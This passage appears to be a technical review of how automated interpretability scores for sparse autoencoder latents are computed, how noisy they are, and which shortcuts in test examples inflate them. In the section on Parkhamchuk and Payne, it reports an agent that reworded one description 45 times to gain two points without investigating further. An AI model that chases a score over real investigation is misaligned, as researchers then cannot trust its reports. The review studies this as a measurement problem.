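- **Description:** the explainer receives the sequences with the highest activations, plus others drawn with probability proportional to their activation. Markers show the active tokens.
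- **Test:** the scorer receives 14 unmarked sequences in random order. Ten are random, two have the highest activations, and two are drawn with probability proportional to their activation.
- **Score:** the share of sequences that the scorer classifies correctly.

This score is plain accuracy, so its baseline is well above 0.5. If the ten random sequences are all inactive, as they usually are for a sparse latent, a scorer that never predicts activity is right on 10 of 14 sequences, or 71%. A description that lets the scorer identify only half of the active sequences can score 12 of 14, or 86%, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.75.

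The protocol also gives strong activations more weight than Delphi's equal groups. Suppose 10% of a latent's active sequences reach a strength of 10 and the rest reach only 1. Drawing in proportion to strength then selects a strong sequence about 53% of the time. The four active test sequences consist of the two strongest and two drawn this way, so about three of the four come from the strongest tenth.

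### The choice of negatives

The choice of inactive test passages, or negatives, matters even more. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it covers every active passage, so its accuracy on those is 100%. If 2% of the negatives contain "stop", its accuracy on the negatives is 98% and its balanced accuracy is 0.99. If half of them contain "stop", the same description of the same latent has a balanced accuracy of only 0.75.

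A description can score almost perfectly on random negatives even when most of the passages that match it in ordinary text are inactive. Suppose the latent is active in one of every 10,000 passages, and "stop" occurs in 20, including the active one. Only one of the 20 passages that match the description is active, so its precision is 5%. But only 19 of the 9,999 inactive passages contain "stop", so the balanced accuracy on random negatives would be 0.999.

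A description that is too narrow is penalised much more. If "don't" and "won't" precede "stop" equally often in the active passages, the description "stop after don't" has perfect precision but misses half of those passages, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. With random negatives, the broad description therefore scores higher than the narrow one. Training or selecting an explainer for high scores would encourage broad descriptions.

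Adding more random negatives doesn't solve this problem at any practical sample size. If a latent is active in one passage in 10,000, a description that wrongly predicts activity on 1% of inactive passages has a precision of only about 1%, but it still has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 random negatives.

A better test includes near misses, passages that resemble the active ones but don't activate the latent. EleutherAI tried to find them by taking passages that activate latents with similar decoder directions, but similar latents may be active on the same passage. EleutherAI also suggested replacing an active word with a synonym that does not activate the latent, or changing the context around the word. A language model could also write counterexamples, but EleutherAI found models unreliable at producing text that almost contains a concept.

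In generation scoring, a language model writes passages to fit the description, and the researchers check how many activate the latent. If a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a model given the description "the word stop" would write many sentences that don't activate it, which would show that the description is too broad. EleutherAI asked for ten passages for each of 300 descriptions and found that a significant fraction of the descriptions did not produce text that activated the latent. Some of these failures may have come from the model that wrote the passages. Generation scoring can also miss descriptions that are too narrow. The description "stop after don't" leaves out "won't", but the sentences written from it would all activate the latent.

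Including near misses among the negatives makes a test harder, but the score still doesn't measure a description's precision on ordinary text, where near misses are much rarer. Scores are comparable only between tests that choose their negatives in the same way.

### FADE's separate measures

To find out whether a description is too broad, too narrow or incomplete, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four measures.

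**Clarity** is a form of generation scoring. A language model writes passages that express the described concept, and the researchers compare the latent's activations on them with its activations on random text. If P is the probability that a generated passage has the higher activation, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

The published formula gives no credit for ties, which are common with SAE latents because most activations are zero. The usual convention counts a tie as half. Suppose a model writes ten passages from the description "the word stop", and the latent is active on the two that contain "don't stop" but inactive on the other eight and on all the random text. P is then 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, and the clarity is 0.2.

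**Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural text. A language model rates whether each passage expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. Puri and colleagues discard the partial cases, on which models agree least. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o's rating on 93% of the passages GPT-4o rated unrelated, 79% of those it rated clear and only 45% of those it rated partial.

**Purity** measures how consistently the latent's strongest activations occur on passages with the concept. It is the average precision over the same rated passages. To compute it, one lowers an activation threshold, records the precision each time another passage with the concept passes the threshold, and averages these values.

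Suppose 10 of 100 passages express the described concept. The latent is active on all 10, but more strongly on 10 others about something unrelated. It is inactive on the remaining 80. Each passage with the concept has a higher activation than 80 of the 90 without it, so responsiveness is 0.78. Purity is only 0.33, because all 10 passages about the unrelated subject rank above those with the concept. This suggests that the latent has a second meaning that the description leaves out.

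**Faithfulness** measures whether changing the latent makes the subject model's output express the concept more often. If R₀ is the share of outputs with the concept when the latent is set to zero, and R is the highest share that any change produces, faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀.

One example in *FADE* is a unit described as "belt" that responded to the idiom "under one's belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, but its clarity was low because most text that a model writes about belts doesn't use the idiom. Another unit responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity.

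Puri and colleagues also tested Transluce's descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found many with high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity. Selecting descriptions by simulation score therefore did little to remove neurons with other, undescribed meanings.

These separate measures also complicate the comparison between neurons and SAE latents. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored significantly higher than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. This partly answers the objection that SAEs benefit from setting weak values to zero. Puri and colleagues got a more mixed result for one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

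| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with about 16,000 latents | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with about 65,000 latents | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The smaller SAE had higher purity than the neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to descriptions that are close to the right concept but not precise enough to produce text that activates the latent.

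All three measures fell in the larger SAE, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally rose with dictionary size. The SAEs came from different layers and training runs, which may account for some of the disagreement. The choice of negative examples probably matters too. Latents in a larger SAE tend to be more specific, so a slightly broad description is more likely to miss the exact condition under which a latent activates. Generated text often exposes that error, which random negatives rarely do. This can't be the whole explanation, because responsiveness and purity also fell, and neither relies on generated text.

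### Checks against people

A scorer can substitute for people only if it applies descriptions roughly as they would. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three annotators on 30 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, the annotators read the active examples, wrote their own description, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the latent. Each annotator made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched the model's.

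The correlation between the scores was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86. This is compatible with the 97.3% match rate, which leaves about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. Each disagreement can change a latent's score by 1/15, or about 0.07, so if most latents have similar, high scores, a few disagreements can noticeably alter their order. The match rate also includes many easy decisions, such as whether a random passage about traders fits a description about round shapes. The study supports using GPT-5-mini to tell good descriptions from very bad ones, but it is weaker evidence that the model can detect small differences.

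Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 left the ranking of the five SAE designs unchanged, and the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. But two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

In a LessWrong post on work from late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether more investigation leads to better scores. They built an agent with tools for testing hypotheses, generating counterexamples and changing a latent's value. They compared its descriptions with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers, who used the website Neuronpedia to examine the latents. All 27 latents came from one Gemma Scope SAE, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the descriptions.

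| Source of description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne infer that the scorer penalises careful descriptions. The experts tried to cover weak activations, exceptions and effects on the model's output, and the scorer had trouble applying these qualifications. For one latent, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any passage that fits the first description also fits the second, and the added phrases are rare in random text, so a scorer that applied both correctly should have given them similar scores.

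The embedding scores support the same conclusion, since the experts' descriptions were almost as good as the others for ranking passages by relevance and did much worse only when the scorer had to answer yes or no. Earlier, EleutherAI found that one person's descriptions of 35 latents scored about as well as a language model's. This suggests that people are not simply bad at the task, and that the later study's more demanding criteria may have lowered the scores.

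Parkhamchuk and Payne also see weak evidence that the quality of the SAE's latents sets a ceiling that no method of describing them can overcome. The expert scores are poor support for this, because a shared ceiling would lead all three methods to score about equally well, and the experts scored 16 points below Delphi. Their low scores fit better with the explanation that the scorer mishandles careful descriptions. If that is right, the scores are little evidence about the latents. Moreover, a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description outperformed both Delphi and the agent. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that its agent improved on descriptions written in one attempt, so the failure to beat Delphi may be specific to Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent.

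With the score as its goal, the agent reworded its description of one latent 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for testing effects on the output, because that information did not improve detection or fuzzing scores.

A high score also didn't guarantee that a description met the researchers' standards. They reviewed Delphi's descriptions of 50 latents by hand and judged 19 (38%) faulty. Seven didn't match the range of text that activated the latent, and seven described the input when the latent was better explained by its effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for what the researchers summed up as "temporal information in formal event announcements".

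### Evaluation without descriptions

An interpretable latent can score low because its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving descriptions out. In their intruder test, a person or a language model receives five passages and must pick the one that doesn't activate the latent. The four active passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. The intruder activates a different latent and has about as many marked tokens as the active passages, but they are chosen at random. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

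Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs, though Claude's were usually somewhat lower. The human scores had correlations of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.50 with detection. Claude's correlation is higher partly because it did the same task as the people, whereas fuzzing and detection also depend on a description.

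They also tried a version that needs less compute, which uses a small embedding model to check whether passages that activate the feature are closer to each other than to passages that don't. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48, probably because the marked tokens had too little effect on the embeddings.

The intruder test can also show whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. For this, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If a latent only indicated whether one concept was present, strong and weak examples would look alike, and accuracy would stay near 20%. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. This is evidence against most of these latents being simple on-or-off indicators of a single concept.

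Leaving out the description doesn't solve the problem of easy negatives. To find the intruder for the "stop" latent, a person only has to notice that the other four passages contain "stop", and may never learn that "don't" or "won't" has to come first. A latent with several meanings can also score well. Suppose it has two unrelated, equally common meanings. Half the time, the four active passages split three to one, so two of the five passages look out of place and the person has to guess between them. Otherwise, the intruder is the only passage that doesn't match any other. The expected accuracy is 75%, higher than the average Paulo and Belrose achieved.

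## Noise and shortcuts in automated scores

A description score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE, such as which passages the researcher samples and which language model writes the description. If these choices change the score more than replacing the SAE would, a gap between two published scores may not reflect any difference between the SAEs. A score can also be high because the way researchers build the test examples reveals the answers.

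### Changing one choice at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They scored up to 267 latents per experiment on simulation, detection, fuzzing and the purity measure from *FADE*. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They then changed one thing at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, a second collection of web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code.
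- **Draw:** five random sets of ten sequences, each taken from the 100 that activate the latent most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the differences between latents with the differences between repeated scores of the same latent:

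ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

Suppose the long-run average scores of different latents have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated scores of the same latent have a standard deviation of 0.20. The ICC is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, so most of the difference between two latents' scores is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues call values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. Each cell in the table below gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

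| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to its simulation and detection scores. Detection was the most consistent test overall, but drawing new examples still changed most latents' detection scores too much for those scores to be a stable property of the latent.

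Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, including rewording, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that it responds to surface wording. The unreliability could also come from their low fuzzing scores, which averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance. Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76 on a different model. If a test barely works for any latent, it has few real differences to measure reliably. The simulation results may also be specific to this study, because its printed prompt asks for one number per text instead of one per token. With 20 texts, a correlation between unrelated numbers varies by about 0.2 from sample to sample.

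On Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variance in simulation scores to the draw and less than 7% to the SAE's architecture. Their more detailed breakdown gives 50% and 2%. These shares exclude differences between latents and depend on how much the tested options differed. Computer code is very different from Wikipedia text, so including both makes the corpus look more important.

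On Pythia, the mean detection score varied more between corpora than between SAE architectures. It rose from 0.655 on the Pile to 0.688 on code, and from 0.657 with a BatchTopK SAE to 0.678 with a Matryoshka SAE. If one paper tested a BatchTopK SAE on code and another tested a Matryoshka SAE on the Pile, the difference between corpora could easily reverse the ranking of the two SAEs.

Architecture was not negligible on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all the differences between architectures on that model as small, but their reported averages and spreads imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. However, the Matryoshka SAE and a standard ReLU SAE had nearly identical detection scores, 0.619 and 0.618, although the standard one had about 4,000 latents active per token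 and the Matryoshka one about 160. Detection scores may therefore miss some aspect of interpretability, since they barely differed despite this 25-fold difference in L0.

### Which latents score highest

Researchers often use scores to choose latents for closer study, so it matters whether the same latents score highest in every run. Van der Ben and colleagues compared lists of the top ten latents from different runs. They divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one, then divided the result by its value for random lists. They call this ratio the lift, and a lift of 1 means the lists overlap as much as they would by chance.

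Two random lists of ten drawn from 239 latents share 0.4 latents on average. On Pythia, the lift between draws, which is the overlap divided by this chance level, was 0.82 for simulation, 2.09 for detection, 1.68 for purity and 6.19 for fuzzing. The top ten by detection score therefore shared about one latent from one draw to the next, and the top ten by fuzzing score shared two or three. When only the wording of the descriptions changed, about nine of the top ten by detection score stayed the same.

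The small size of the test may explain much of this. Each detection score came from ten active and ten inactive sequences. If the scorer rejected every inactive sequence and had the same 22% chance of recognising each active one for every latent, the average score would be 0.61, and chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.065. The real scores on Pythia had almost the same average and a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. A ranking based on so few sequences is mostly chance, so the result does not show that detection would be equally unstable with the 200 passages per latent that Paulo and colleagues typically use.

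A latent's score can vary widely even when its description barely changes. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly the same description, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Researchers therefore cannot use the consistency of an explainer's descriptions to check whether a score is reliable.

The top ten latents by simulation score overlapped no more than expected by chance between the Pile and C4. Both are general collections of web text, so latents specific to one kind of text cannot explain all of the variation between corpora.

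Researchers knew before SAEs that the interpretation of a neuron can depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, could suggest one simple concept in one corpus and a different concept in another. Each corpus covered only a narrow part of English, so a pattern that was clear in one might not hold elsewhere. They recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets. An automated score from a single corpus also might not hold on other text.

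### Stable averages, unstable latents

Chanin's audit of SAEBench seems to contradict these results. He ran the benchmark's automated interpretability test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama 3.1 8B, had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.004.

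Both results can be true because SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents. If the noise in each latent's score is independent, the noise in the average is smaller by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. In the ICC example above, where repeated scores of one latent had a standard deviation of 0.20, the average over 1,000 latents would have a standard deviation of about 0.006. The average would be precise even though the individual scores would be nearly useless for choosing latents.

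Chanin also repeated the test with the same 1,000 latents each time, instead of a new random selection. The standard deviation was then 0.002 to 0.003, depending on the SAE. Multiplying by 32 gives about 0.06 to 0.09 for a single latent, which is equivalent to judging about one of the 14 sequences in a test differently.

The two studies also varied different things. Chanin kept the corpus, explainer and scorer the same, so his standard deviation of 0.004 applies to comparisons of SAEs scored with the same pipeline, not to comparisons between papers. He calculates that if each SAE is scored once, the gap between two SAEs must exceed 3.93 standard deviations, or about 0.016, for 95% confidence that it is not noise. The multiplier is large because both scores are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about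 0.009.

Averaging over latents does not reduce noise that affects them all in the same way, and something like this seems to have happened in van der Ben and colleagues' study. Their mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, which fits Chanin's result, but the mean simulation score was 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124. If the draws had been independent for each latent, averages over 239 latents should have differed by only about 0.02.

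On Apertus, the five draws had mean simulation scores of 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128, which put them in the same order as on Pythia. Their order by purity also matched. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. More plausibly, each draw used one random seed for everything, and so picked sequences from the same positions in every latent's ranked list. Van der Ben and colleagues do not discuss the pattern.

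A shift shared by all latents lowers the ICC and can make its estimate negative, without changing which latents score highest. Removing this shift from the simulation scores would raise the ICC between draws to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. Individual latents' scores would still be unreliable, but the share of variance attributed to the draw is probably inflated.

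### Telling similar SAEs apart

A precise average score is useful only if better SAEs score higher. Chanin tested this by scoring SAEs repeatedly during training. In one set, he saved 28 snapshots of each of four very different SAEs: BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs with 50 or 100 active latents per token. A good measure should generally rise during training, and it should differ more between SAEs than it fluctuates from one snapshot to the next.

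The automated interpretability score did rise. The differences between the four SAEs were 1.8 times as large as the fluctuations, compared with 14.2 times for mean squared error. Chanin says that at such low ratios, picking the better SAE from one snapshot is roughly a coin flip. That seems too pessimistic for a ratio of 1.8, because if the differences and the fluctuations are both normally distributed, one snapshot would rank a random pair of SAEs correctly about 84% of the time. But these SAEs were chosen to be very different, so the figure would probably be lower for more similar ones.

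The second set contained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each trained from three random seeds. Chanin could then compare the differences between variants with the differences between training runs of the same variant. Only 7 of 34 metrics separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance:

- the four reconstruction measures (squared error, explained variance, and two based on the model's predictions);
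- two versions of sae-probes, which tests how well a simple classifier can recognise labelled concepts from only one or five latents, using 113 datasets;
- one part of RAVEL, which tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, and leave its other attributes alone.

The automated interpretability score was not among them. The 34 metrics are not all independent, because they include several settings of the same test. On several of the others, each of the three training seeds gave a different winner. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings also fell, from 0.44 on the very different SAEs to 0.08 on the similar ones.

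Chanin advises against using two of SAEBench's tests at all. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender. It switches off the latents most related to the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the confusion disappears. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents that matter most for recognising one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. With 500 latents switched off, both tests gave lower scores to SAEs trained for longer.

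Both also did badly on artificial activations built from 16,384 features whose directions Chanin knew. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations and compared their scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. At the standard setting of ten latents, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with the closeness of the match. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 at that setting but −0.64 with 500 latents. Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on this metric than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

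Artificial activations come with no text to describe, so Chanin tested description scores by damaging a real SAE in two ways and running a smaller version of SAEBench's test with 200 latents. Shuffling the decoder's directions among the latents left the automated interpretability score at 0.790, because the encoder alone determines when a latent is active. The score therefore contains no information about whether the directions are right. Replacing the weights with random ones lowered the score to 0.694, slightly below the 0.714 that a scorer would get on SAEBench's usual mix of sequences by always predicting that the latent is inactive.

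### Answers hidden in the test examples

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for clues to the right answer in how researchers build test examples.

The main experiment used Neuronpedia's stored results of fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, for 500 random latents of a GPT-2 small SAE. Neuronpedia's active passages are 17 tokens long and almost always centred on the token with the strongest activation, so the central token is nearly always marked. Inactive passages have no strongest activation, so the program marks tokens at random positions. Because it resets its random seed each time, it marks the same positions in every inactive passage for a given latent, and these almost never include the centre.

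A scorer can therefore answer "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without looking at the text or the description. Chen found that this rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that did the original scoring averaged 0.838, with 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code and infer which version had been used. The main uncertainty is where the marks fell in the inactive passages. If those marks were instead spread evenly over the 17 tokens, an average of 3.6 marks would include the centre about 21% of the time. The rule's balanced accuracy would then fall to 0.880, and the rule would beat the stored scorers on 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not a statistically clear lead.

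Another shortcut uses the number of marked tokens, regardless of their positions. In an active passage, the program marks only tokens that reach at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In an inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens, including weak ones. Inactive passages therefore have 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. A rule that uses only the number of marks has a balanced accuracy of 0.969.

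The shortcuts vary between programs. Neuronpedia's newer results for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the strongest activation can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores only 0.552, but counting marks still scores 0.981. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Delphi also reuses a random seed when it selects examples, so 10 of the 50 test examples for each latent had already been shown to the explainer. SAEBench avoids the marking shortcuts because its test passages have no marks.

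When the test combines top and random excerpts, a simulation can also score well by predicting which excerpts contain activity, without identifying the active tokens. Suppose a latent's true values are (0, 0, 8, 0) in one passage and (0, 0, 0, 0) in another. Predicting 1 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.38, even though the prediction doesn't show which token is active. In OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL, the five excerpts with the strongest activations come first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of those five excerpts. The average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 had no information about the order, so it could not have used this shortcut.

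To separate the two kinds of success, Chen splits the simulation score into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' averages. η² and η̂² are the shares of variance in the true and predicted values that lie between passages. The first part rewards finding the right tokens within a passage, and the second recognising which passages are more active. In the two-passage example, the whole score of 0.38 comes from the second part.

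### Did the scorers use the shortcuts?

A language model may not use a shortcut even if the data contains one. Chen looked at the few fuzzing examples in which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five inactive passages with a marked centre. There is little sign that the scorers relied on the centre, but 16 examples are too few to rule out a small effect.

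The evidence on whether scorers used the number of marks is less clear. They did somewhat better on latents for which counting marks worked well, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but both methods may work better on latents that respond to something very specific.

Chen also tested whether the shortcuts change which latents look most interpretable. He cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text so that the activation would not always be at the centre. For each of 49 latents, five windows contained an activation at a random position and five were completely random. Guessing the same position for every latent gave a correlation of only 0.015, even with the best position chosen in hindsight.

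Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, simulated the latents with an average score of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the randomly cut windows. The windows were also longer and included a larger share of random text, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The latents ranked similarly on both kinds of text, with a correlation of 0.73. The test did not show that the shortcut had changed the order, but with only one scorer and 49 latents, it could have missed a moderate change.

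Chen tested whether Jev was using the descriptions by giving it descriptions of other latents. Jev's score on the randomly cut windows fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Most of Jev's original score, 0.285 of the 0.331, came from finding the right tokens within a window. These results show that a language model can do the task by reading the description, but not that every published score was obtained that way.

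Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description, and if shuffling the descriptions removes the advantage. This standard is strict enough to reject a scorer that does use the descriptions. On Neuronpedia's passages, Jev scored well below the 0.72 achieved by always predicting activity on the centre token, but shuffling the descriptions removed 94% of its score there too, so it was clearly using them. When the examples contain a strong shortcut, a scorer may lose to a simple rule because of the examples rather than a fault in the scorer.

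These shortcuts are more dangerous when researchers train a model on such examples. Chen trained a small network to predict activations from descriptions and Neuronpedia's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438. On the randomly cut windows, the network trained with descriptions scored only 0.193. Anyone who trains a scorer, or trains an explainer to raise a scorer's ratings, could therefore get higher scores without better descriptions.

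Both kinds of shortcut can be fixed. Cutting passages at random positions removes the clue in the centre. For fuzzing, the program could copy the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen active passage of the same length. A rule based only on the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. Chen proved this but did not build such a test.

### What to report with a score

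Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for published scores that covers the corpus, the selection of examples, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer, which they kept fixed, but Paulo and colleagues found that weaker scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores. Results from the other two studies suggest several more additions.

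| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Text | Name, size and type of the corpus; whether each text began with the special beginning token |
| Latents | How many, how the researchers chose them, and which ones they excluded |
| Examples | Numbers of active and inactive passages, their length, how the researchers chose and cut them, and whether the explainer saw any of them |
| Language models | Names and versions of the explainer and the scorer, and the prompts |
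| Score | The exact formula, and the result of always giving the same answer |
| Repeats | Number of draws or seeds, and how much the average varied |
| Controls | The best score without reading the description, and the score with shuffled descriptions |

Some of these seemingly minor details have large effects. When Chen recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's passages, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.98 with the special token that begins a text, but only 0.08 without it. On Apertus, requiring ten active examples per latent would have excluded about half of van der Ben and colleagues' latents, and the remaining latents would not have been a random sample of the original set.

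The right measure of stability depends on the claim. A claim that one SAE has a higher average score than another should be judged against how much the average varies between seeds, and for similar designs that variation should include SAEs trained from different seeds. For claims about particular latents, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 as a warning.

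Averaging a latent's scores over several draws makes them more reliable. If the noise is independent, the ICC of an average over m draws is

m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

The detection scores on Pythia had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.18 between single draws. Averaging 5 draws would raise it to about 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07, reaching the same level would take about 40 draws.

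## Whether good scores show that real features were found

An SAE can earn precise scores on tests without shortcuts and still consist of latents that match nothing in the subject model. To conclude from good scores that an SAE has found real features, one has to accept three premises:

- Each activation is a sum of a few feature directions.
- Only the true directions can reconstruct activations well with few active latents.
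- Only latents that match true features are easy to describe.

Researchers have tested these premises on artificial data whose features they know. They have also used null models, which are comparison systems built so that they cannot have learned what a score is supposed to detect.

### Whether activations behave like sums

If an activation is a sum of features, adding a property to the text should add latents without switching off the ones already active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They recorded which latents were active on the noun, then added up to five adjectives before it.

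The adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. Sufficiently wide SAEs passed the same kind of test on artificial activations that really were sums. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the lost latents, because Matryoshka SAEs, which resist absorption, lost them at similar rates.

Some of this loss is legitimate. For example, a latent for "the word straight after 'a'" should switch off when "yellow" comes between "a" and "shovel". The measure also treats a latent that barely dropped below its threshold the same as one that lost a strong activation. Of the lost latents that had been active earlier in the model, about 80% had encoder values close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative values. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple sum of human concepts, but it does not show whether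 the mismatch comes from the model or the SAE.

### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction implies correct directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the dictionary size and sparsity both matched the data.

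In one version of the data, every feature was active on 0.625% of the activations. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each activation leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

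In the other version, the features' frequencies varied widely, as they seem to in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Frequent features dominate the training loss because errors on a feature add to the loss each time it occurs. The frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarer half for only 0.7%. Because the features have similar strengths when active, these percentages are also roughly their shares of the variance. So an SAE could miss the rarer half of the features and lose less than 1% of explained variance.

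This artificial problem is probably more crowded than a real model. Suppose 20 of the random directions are active with strength 1. The component of their sum along an inactive direction is typically about 0.45 in size, but it exceeds 1 for about 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions, which then look active too. In the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 of 73,728 random directions active, only about 5 inactive ones would exceed 1. The recovery rates of 7% to 9% are therefore a poor estimate of how many features SAEs find in language models, but they do show that a mostly wrong dictionary can explain 71% of the variance.

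Explained variance can still help to rank SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also trained eight SAEs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features, and measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. Ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gave almost the same order as ranking them by recovery. However, three SAEs with nearly equal explained variance (89% or 90%) had average similarities of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.64.

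### SAEs with random parts

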